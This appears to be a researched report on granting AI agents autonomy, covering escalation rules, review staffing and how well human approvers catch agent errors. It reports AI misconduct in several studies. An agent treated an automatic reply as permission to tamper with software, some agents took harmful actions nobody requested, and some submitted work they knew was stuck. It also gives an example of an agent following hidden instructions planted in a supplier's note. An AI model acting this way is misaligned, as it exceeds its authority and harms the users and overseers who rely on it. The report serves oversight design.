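```

A system that gets 1% of claims seriously wrong would still have a chance of 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, of passing a test of 300 claims with no serious errors. By convention, statisticians set the 95% upper limit at the error rate where this chance is exactly 5%, which for 300 claims is 0.99%. The true rate may well be much lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of about 1%. At 10,000 claims a month, that would mean about 100 serious errors a month.

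A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of cases.

| Cases checked, with no serious error | Highest rate still allowed at 95% confidence | Serious errors a month at that rate, with 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 295 |
| 300 | 1% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single serious error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do and how often employees make them. If staff get 2% of claims seriously wrong, 300 cases without a serious error are fairly reassuring. Even 30,000 such cases may be too few for an action that could ruin someone.

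The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. Suppose the 300 claims came from 30 faulty batches of crockery, each with ten nearly identical claims, and the system always gets all the claims in a batch right or all of them wrong. The shop then has only 30 independent cases, and the limit rises to 9.5%. If only 15 of the 300 claims concerned electrical goods, the test result is still consistent with an error rate of 18% on those, so the shop should extend the system's authority one category at a time. Testing on more past claims would not show what will happen once fraudsters learn which claims the system pays.

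A clean record is also evidence about only one version of the system. If the shop finds an error, retrains the system and runs it on the same 300 claims, a perfect score proves little, because those claims have now influenced the system. Most of the earlier evidence also no longer applies when a supplier replaces the model behind an agent.

### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

After shadow mode, the shop can let the system decide a small share of claims on its own. If it decides 5% of them, or 500 a month, a serious error rate of 1% would cause about five errors a month, compared with 100 if it decided every claim. Employees still have to audit claims to catch these errors. They have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one if they audit all 500, but only about a 40% chance if they audit 50.

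Releasing a system in stages can expose problems at each stage. *Fluid Socio-Technical (Trans)formation of an AI system* (Ruissalo, Penttinen and Asatiani, 2022) describes a large Finnish accounting firm that built a system to fill in the accounting entries and VAT on purchase invoices. A small group of accountants tried it from February to August 2020, and their feedback exposed many bugs. In September the firm released it for about 100 client companies. Within weeks it was producing so many wrong entries that the accountants had more work than before.

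One reason was that the developers had used a limited test database. Once they had the full history of each client, accuracy improved. The firm then let accountants switch the system on for one client at a time, based on its estimated accuracy for that client. The system listed its less confident answers for the accountants to check.

But in December the firm extended the system to a large share of its clients, although it had known for months about a problem with VAT deductions that one model was still getting wrong. The accountants had no easy way to check those deductions until the developers added a column to a report. Releasing a system in stages protects people only if a known fault can stop the next stage. An organisation should therefore write down beforehand what results each stage requires, as in the Danish forms.

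It should also decide in advance when to withdraw autonomy. Suppose the shop audits 300 claims a month and stops automatic payments if it finds two or more serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is 0.1%, this rule causes a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the rate has risen to 1%, the rule catches the increase in the first month about 80% of the time. The shop can reasonably require much less evidence to withdraw autonomy than to grant it, because a needless pause only causes delays.

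Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the system or to the earlier way of working. It stops further errors but doesn't recover money already paid out, so the shop also needs a list of the affected payments. Returning to the earlier way of working also requires staff who can do the work. The Danish case workers could mute a model partly because they still knew how to do its work. If the shop has let its refund staff go, it can switch the system off but has nobody to handle 10,000 claims a month.

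### What organisations now allow

Most organisations still seem to give agents little autonomy. Business Standard reports on a 2026 survey of 500 large organisations by the IT company Infosys and the advisory firm HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and 16% had deployed agents across the whole organisation. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. The answers are self-reported, and Infosys sells services in this market, but other surveys have also found organisations to be cautious.

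Software companies have gone further in giving work to AI. Google says AI now writes 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024 (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). Human developers review this code, so the figure doesn't measure how much AI decides.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The 88% figure comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and implies that AI produced roughly one change in eight without such help. It doesn't show who had authority over those changes, since a person can approve a change without having steered it. It also doesn't show that the other 88% were beyond the system's abilities, because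 a lab may keep people involved as a matter of policy.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, its coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, so it probably reflects users' growing willingness to let the agent run as well as the agent's abilities. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

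Anthropic also examined tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. These figures are rough, because a language model made the classifications and Anthropic couldn't see what happened outside its own systems. Even a share of 0.8% amounts to 8,000 irreversible actions in every million tool calls.

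## When a system should hand a case to a person

A list of permitted actions doesn't settle every case, because a system can be wrong about a claim that is well within its limits. The shop also needs a rule for escalation, which means passing a case from the system to a person. The shop has to set that rule by weighing the cost of a person's review against the likely cost of a mistake and how many mistakes the review catches.

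### Chow's rule

In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow analysed character-reading machines that could reject an unclear character instead of guessing. Rejecting more characters reduces errors but gives people more work. Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and *c* to a rejection, and the machine answers only when its probability of being right is above 1 − *c*. If the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of that for an error, this probability must be above 80%. The machine doesn't need the exact probability, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, because it would answer at either 88% or 96%.

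A fixed price for rejection makes sense if somebody then reliably gets the answer right. The shop's reviewers may miss errors, so a usable version needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the system is right
- *C*, the cost of an error
- *r*, the cost of a review
- *d*, the chance that the reviewer catches an error

If the system acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it escalates, the shop pays for the review and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, which comes to r + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × C. Acting alone is cheaper when:

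```
(1 − p) × C × d < r      or, put another way,      p > 1 − r / (C × d)
```

The left side of the first version is the loss that a review can be expected to prevent.

Suppose a refund to the wrong bank account costs the shop £400. A review takes eight minutes of an employee's time at £37.50 an hour, so it costs £5. (*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) also calculates review cost from time and hourly pay, in a similar rule for content moderation.) If the reviewer catches every error, the system should act alone when its confidence is above 1 − 5/400, or 98.75%. If the reviewer catches only half, the threshold falls to 1 − 5/200, or 97.5%.

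This assumes that reviewers add no errors. If the reviewer who catches half the errors also overturns 1% of correct answers, and each of these mistakes costs £400, the threshold falls to about 95.6%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule from the share of answers still wrong after review. It concludes that no single threshold suits every field on a form, because fields differ in how much an error costs and how well people check them.

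### What weak review does to the rule

When the reviewer is less effective, the confidence threshold for acting alone is lower, so the system acts alone more often. This follows from comparing the cost of acting alone with the cost of review. At 97% confidence, acting alone costs the shop an average of £12 per payment.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | System acts alone above | Cost of escalating at 97% confidence |
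|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.75% | £5.00 |
| 50% | 97.5% | £11.00 |
| 25% | 95% | £14.00 |
| 10% | 87.5% | £15.80 |

A reviewer who catches a quarter of the errors saves £3 per payment and costs £5. The shop therefore does better without that review, although skipping it doesn't make the payments any safer. If the reviewer caught less than 1.25% of the errors, review would not be worth £5 at any level of confidence.

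The rule compares only two options, but the shop can also choose not to take the action at all. Suppose it gains £8 in saved time and goodwill each time it pays into a new account instead of refunding the original card. With a perfect reviewer, these payments are worth making. But the shop loses £3 on each payment if the reviewer catches only half the errors, and £4 if the system acts alone. It should then forbid payments to new accounts until review improves. An organisation that escalates its riskiest actions to people who rarely catch errors pays for review but keeps most of the risk. It therefore needs to measure *d*, for instance with blind audits.

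### When the stated confidence is wrong

The rule also needs a reliable value for *p*. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 990 of every 1,000 claims marked 99% are correct. Chow assumed the probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are very inaccurate.

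Suppose the system reports 99% confidence on a group of claims but gets only 95% of them right. It acts alone, at an average cost of £20 per claim, when even the reviewer who catches half the errors would have reduced the cost to £15. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias in confidence shifts the threshold by the same amount. If a system overstates its confidence by four points and is set to act above 97.5%, it acts whenever its true accuracy is above 93.5%. An underconfident system wastes reviewers' time on claims it should have handled alone.

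Confidence scores can be well calibrated without being useful. A system that assigns 90% confidence to every claim, and is right on 90% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the shop choose which claims to check.

The same confidence score can also correspond to different error rates on different tasks. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a model that judges other models' answers. Among judgements with at least 90% confidence, 2.1% were wrong on one benchmark and 6.5% on another. The shop should therefore check the scores against its own claims. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1.25% of claims above the threshold are wrong, it would need to audit about 240 of them and find no errors. Labelling more cases can also reduce the number that people have to review. In the same study, raising the number of labelled cases used to set the threshold from 96 to 384 cut the typical escalation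 rate from 32% to 13%, and the error rate also fell.

### Learning which cases people handle better

A confidence threshold does not account for how well the person receiving a case can judge it. Suppose a system has 80% confidence in its decisions on two claims, one with a photograph of a cracked bowl and one with a receipt that may be forged. Employees judge cracked bowls correctly 95% of the time but suspicious receipts only 60% of the time. A 90% threshold would send them both claims, but if accuracy is the only concern, they should get only the claim for the bowl.

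In learning to defer, the developer trains the system to decide which cases to hand to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel set out the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag showed that if there is no penalty for asking the person, the best policy is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the system. Their method can also include a penalty for asking.

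It needs past cases that record the right answer and what the person decided. The developer adds one more possible output, "defer", to the system's usual answers, and training then minimises this penalty:

```
−log(probability given to the right answer)
−log(probability given to "defer")     [only where the person was right]
```

Training makes the right answer more likely for every claim, and makes "defer" more likely only for claims that employees got right. Because the probabilities of all the outputs add up to 1, "defer" is the most probable output mainly for claims that employees handle well and that are hard for the system.

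Training the two parts together has another advantage over comparing the system's confidence with an estimate of the employee's, because a small model can then sacrifice accuracy on claims that people handle well and use its limited capacity on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag argue that the method of Madras and colleagues doesn't allow this adaptation.

The drawback is that the system needs employees' decisions on a wide range of cases, including ones it would normally settle alone, along with the right answers. Many of the experts in Mozannar and Sontag's experiments were simulated. The system also learns how particular people perform in particular conditions, so it may defer badly after half the team has left. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises existing methods for assuming that human performance never changes. It models reviewers whose accuracy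 falls as they tire, but they are also simulated.

### Triggers that ignore confidence

Some cases should go to a person however confident the system is, and the simplest trigger is the amount at stake. If a review costs £5 and catches half the errors, it is worth doing unless the system's confidence is above 80% for a £50 error, 97.5% for a £400 error or 99.75% for a £4,000 error. Checking that the system is right 99.75% of the time would take about 1,200 audited claims without an error. Large claims are rare, so a cap in pounds is easier to defend than a confidence score that nobody can verify.

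An irreversible step should trigger a handoff to a person because it removes options the agent had before. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats the choice of when to ask for help as a stopping problem, in which waiting may show whether the agent needs help, but the agent may do something permanent in the meantime. The agent should therefore ask before the first permanent step, even if it expects to learn more later. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, has an approval mode that always requires a person's consent to submit a job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. The mode also always requires consent to write to files outside the user's project, since an agent could otherwise change its own permissions.

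Unfamiliar input needs its own check. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. The system's confidence may well be low for an ambiguous case, such as a photograph in which a crack could be a shadow, but it may give a wrong answer with high confidence when a customer claims for a product the shop has never sold. A filter can catch novel cases before they reach the system, as the Danish Business Authority's filter did with pictures that weren't documents.

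A legal right to a human decision also applies however confident the system is. For example, Malaysia has proposed a right to human review, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026).

A complaint or a request to speak to a person should also be a reason to hand over a case, and timing seems to matter. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. An AI agent answered standard enquiries while customer service workers supervised it. The researchers compared chats from each kind of handover with similar chats that people had handled from the start.

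| What happened | Share of 11,069 chats | Length of chat | Customer rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated because the enquiry was beyond the agent | 44.1% | 19% longer | No detectable change |
| Software escalated because the customer seemed frustrated | 8.6% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower |

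Handovers prompted by customer frustration came late in the chat, and the workers who received them wrote less and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should step in earlier. The evidence is suggestive, because the experiment assigned workers at random but not the reasons for handover. Customers in the matched chats may never have become angry, and angry customers give low ratings no matter who serves them.

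Ordinary software can apply all these triggers without relying on the agent's judgement. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which signals from the conversation can prompt a proposed handover, but fixed rules determine whether it happens.

### Staffing the queue

An escalation rule also commits the organisation to a workload. If a system handles 10,000 cases a day and escalates 4%, people must review 400. If each reviewer can handle 60 a day, the organisation needs seven reviewers.

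Seven reviewers leave little margin, because they can handle only 420 cases a day. Even if each case escalates independently, more than 420 escalations will arrive on about one day in seven, and one absence cuts capacity to 360. Real escalations also cluster, for instance when a faulty batch of crockery goes out. If the escalation rate rises to 6%, the organisation needs ten reviewers. In the Taobao experiment, a person took over in 65% of the agent's chats. At that rate, 10,000 cases would require 109 reviewers working at the same pace.

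Seven people asked to review 500 cases would have to rush and would probably catch fewer errors, so it is better to choose which cases to drop. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends ranking cases by what a review could change, instead of by risk alone. For example, a sent email may be very likely to contain a mistake, but a reviewer can't unsend it. In the paper's test, both rankings reduced exposure to wrong answers about equally when people could review 20% of outputs, so the simpler ranking by risk alone may often be good enough.

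### When nobody answers in time

A system can hand over a case only if there is someone to receive it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a refund agent whose policy required it to escalate to a supervisor. The agent asked the customer for the supervisor's email address and, when the customer pointed out the mistake, promised that a supervisor would be in touch within one business day.

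The recipient also needs enough information to decide without starting again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends handing over the original request word for word, what the agent has done and tried, why it stopped, the saved state of the task, and a next step clearly marked as a suggestion.

Every escalation should have a time limit and a default that the organisation chooses beforehand. For most payments, the default should be to leave the money where it is. If nobody has looked at a claim after four hours, it could go to a second person, and after a day the customer could get a message saying when to expect an answer. When delay causes the harm, the default should be to act. For example, if a customer reports that a heater caught fire, the shop should suspend sales of that heater until someone reviews the report, because it can easily resume them.

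*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, lets an agent ask a person a short question with fixed options and a default that applies if they don't reply in time. In its example, a customer with two orders mentions cancelling one. A default is convenient, but it should be an action that staff can undo. If the agent cancels the wrong order and the last item then sells to someone else, staff can't restore the order when a late reply arrives.

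Agents and the software around them must not treat silence as consent. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's model would tamper, without permission, with software that others rely on. The model often asked before acting, but an automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. The results come from the ten scenarios in which the model had misbehaved most in early testing, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. They still show why an automatic reply should state that nobody has approved the action, and why the software should block the action until a named person approves it.

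### Whether agents know when to stop and ask

Fixed triggers can't cover every case, so organisations also rely on agents to notice when they need help. In experiments from 2026, agents did this badly unless somebody had told them when to ask.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight language models to predict decisions with known outcomes, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. When the researchers told the models how accurate a simple rule was on similar cases, all of them escalated less as that accuracy rose. But one model escalated half the time at about 53% accuracy, while others would have escalated most cases even at 100%. Without that information, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons.

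Instructions improved the decisions. With errors penalised four times as heavily as escalations and more time to reason, GPT-5-mini chose the option with the lower expected penalty 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. Training a small model on worked examples taught it the arithmetic of Chow's rule but not how to estimate its own chance of error. Its score rose to nearly 100%, but only when the prompt stated its accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%.

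In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and withheld three to five necessary facts from each. Agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question concerned a missing fact. The four models completed 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when they were given all the facts, but 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask. The GPT models rarely asked. Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

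That drop is large partly because missing one fact fails the whole task. An agent that spots each of four gaps 80% of the time will spot all four only 41% of the time. The study also found that rewarding a smaller model for relevant questions and penalising it for irrelevant ones improved both its questions and its results. Training on database tasks helped with programming too.

An agent that asked about everything would be useless too, so *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask. An agent must get both versions right to score, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should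 act and 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. They were no more careful when the task would change something than when it only called for a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Language models wrote the tasks and helped to grade them, although human checkers rated at least 94% of a sample as well designed.

Newer models still ask users too few questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users often left requirements out of their requests for information. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of these runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

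Counting successes can hide lucky guesses. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined 78 runs in which agents had picked the right item after an ambiguous request. In 69 of them, the agent had chosen while at least two items still fitted the request, so it had guessed.

A separate controller can help an agent decide whether to ask the user or act, but the gains so far are small. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried each available option: ask the user, look something up, take a reversible action or take an irreversible one. They then trained a small model on the results to choose for the agent. It raised the benchmark's overall score by at most 0.0575, and the evidence that learning to rank the options helped was weaker once they accounted for similarities between tasks. Their list of options is still useful because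 it separates asking the user from looking something up, and an agent that can look up an order number shouldn't interrupt anyone to ask for it.

Agents do much better with explicit instructions about when to ask. On tasks that involved taking an action, the agents in *PersonaCUABench* checked back in 78% of runs where the user had asked to review first, compared with 16% of runs where the user had told them to act. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers in a regulated industry and routes their cases. More than 90% of its handovers were appropriate, and it handed over more than 90% of the cases that needed a person. Its job was narrow, and specialists had helped to define the business rules. For the shop, telling the agent to ask whenever the name on a bank account differs from the name on the order will probably work better than telling it to ask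 when unsure.

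## Whether a person who approves each action catches the errors

Many policies on machine learning systems assume that a person who has to approve each action will stop the harmful ones. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 policy documents that call for human oversight. Canada's directive, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's system could have a high impact.

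Suppose the shop's refund agent needs an employee's approval before it pays into a new bank account. The approval step protects the shop only if five things are true:

- The employee sees the relevant facts, such as a different name on the account and the order.
- The employee understands that this may mean fraud.
- The employee has time to look.
- The employee is still paying attention at the 200th request.
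- The employee is free to refuse, without having to defend each refusal to a manager.

If any of these is false, the shop's records will look the same, because they show only that somebody clicked "approve".

### A test with 1,053 dangerous commands

Before making an automatic check the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether people who approve each action catch dangerous ones. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

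Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automatic check, a second model that judges commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). As the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, that still leaves 11% that it would have let through. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
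| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many, could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, since testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

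The testers had less reason to refuse than most developers do, because they worked in a test environment, on unfamiliar code, with nothing of their own at risk. However, they were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Developers protecting their own work would probably refuse more often, but even at three times the testers' rate, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

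The check's 89% may also overstate its performance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. The article also warns against replacing careful human review with the check on high-stakes infrastructure.

If the shop's reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, a £5 review of a payment that could lose £400 would be worth its cost only when the system's confidence was below about 91%.

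### What happened in real sessions

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts in ordinary use is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. Anthropic therefore also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

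Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was 2.4% among flagged sessions with the automatic check. Such unrequested harmful actions were also more common with manual approval at every other level of severity.

Unlike the experiment, this comparison covered real projects with real consequences, but nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automatic ones. The same percentages would then mean 63 serious cases with manual approval and 72 with the check. The comparison is fair evidence that manual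 approval lets serious harm through, but it doesn't show that the check more than halves the harm.

### What the reviewer can see

An approval prompt often leaves out the facts that would justify a refusal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and counted user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the agent acted without an approval prompt. In 31, it attributed the problem to prompts that showed a command but not its effects. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

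Sometimes no single approval prompt could reveal the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the user can spot the breach only by connecting the file to the earlier step of copying the invoices.

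Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps approvers to have better information. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asked them to judge twelve requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
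| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's rules and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better approval screens more than halved unsafe approvals, mostly by adding facts. Organising those facts reduced unsafe approvals further, but that reduction may be due to chance, since the range of plausible effects included zero. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of unsafe requests, even though such requests were far more common than they would be in most jobs.

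More information can also raise confidence without improving decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster than with the ordinary record of steps, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

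One possible remedy is to have people review plans instead of steps. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that users read them, but it doesn't show that they catch errors, because a user may reject a plan as a matter of taste. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison in which the method of oversight had more effect on how many problematic actions people faced than on how well they corrected them. A good plan may therefore prevent problematic actions without making anyone better at spotting them. A plan also can't reveal instructions that the agent encounters later, such as those in the supplier's note.

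### Automation bias and fading attention

Reviewers who have every relevant fact may still follow the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of looking and thinking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition that covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. For example, an employee might overlook a forged receipt because the refund agent didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as an employee might by refusing a valid claim because the agent advised it.

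Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The system was simulated and its errors were frequent, so the size of the effect could differ in a real clinic.

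Even a person who distrusts a machine can lose vigilance and stop noticing its errors. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. Improving the refund agent could therefore make its reviewers worse at catching its errors, although fewer might get through overall because the agent would make fewer.

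If an employee decides on a claim before seeing the agent's recommendation, the recommendation can't influence that first judgement. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and found greater benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together. Both findings may be right, because a first judgement protects against a wrong recommendation but may also make people cling to their own mistakes when the system is right. Judging first also takes more time, since the employee has to do the job in full, so it suits cases where an error would be serious and the employee is about as accurate as the system.

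*Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, summarises experiments in flight simulators. Making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, and so did teaching them about the bias and encouraging them to verify the system. Adding a second crew member did not help. A second signature may therefore not make an approval much safer, especially if the second person can see that the first has approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) still lists review by a second person as a possible safeguard for consequential actions. A second reviewer would probably add more if they decided the case separately.

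An organisation can insert known errors among the real cases to keep reviewers alert. An experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) suggests how long that alertness might last. Thirty-six programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks didn't catch, and in two others it failed the checks. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

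Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. If attention fades that fast, organisations would have to plant errors very often to keep reviewers alert. However, these numbers are small, and programmers did no better overall after a visible failure than before one. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen their earlier results. Practice may explain some of that rise, but the rise still suggests that reviewers should learn promptly which planted errors they missed.

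Planted errors can also be used to measure what share of errors a reviewer catches. If an employee catches 7 of 50 planted errors, the employee's true catch rate is probably between 7% and 26%. The shop must make sure that approving a planted refund pays nobody, as the vendor did with the dangerous commands.

If fatigue caused the whole fall in refusals from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study, cutting the number of prompts could at best bring refusals back to 17%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no improvement from fewer prompts. In that experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages.

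People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. When a model let eight safe actions through and asked about the other ten, people blocked 53.9% of the seven. A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They faced about 11 prompts each but blocked only about 40%. They had mostly told the assistant to ask first, and when it asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far.

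The experiment lasted about 11 minutes, so it could hardly test what happens after hundreds of prompts. People may also have wanted some of the seven actions. Of those asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the result suggests that removing some prompts doesn't by itself make people read the remaining ones more critically.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that an "always allow" button reduces fatigue from approval prompts by quietly widening what the agent may do. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they note that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. A tool that makes a permission permanent after repeated approvals may therefore be relying on approvals given without proper review.

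### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. This weakens one possible reason for requiring approval, that people and AI usually make better decisions together than either does alone.

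When people were better than AI at a task, combining the two improved on both people alone and AI alone by 0.46. When AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than AI alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, as in an approval step.

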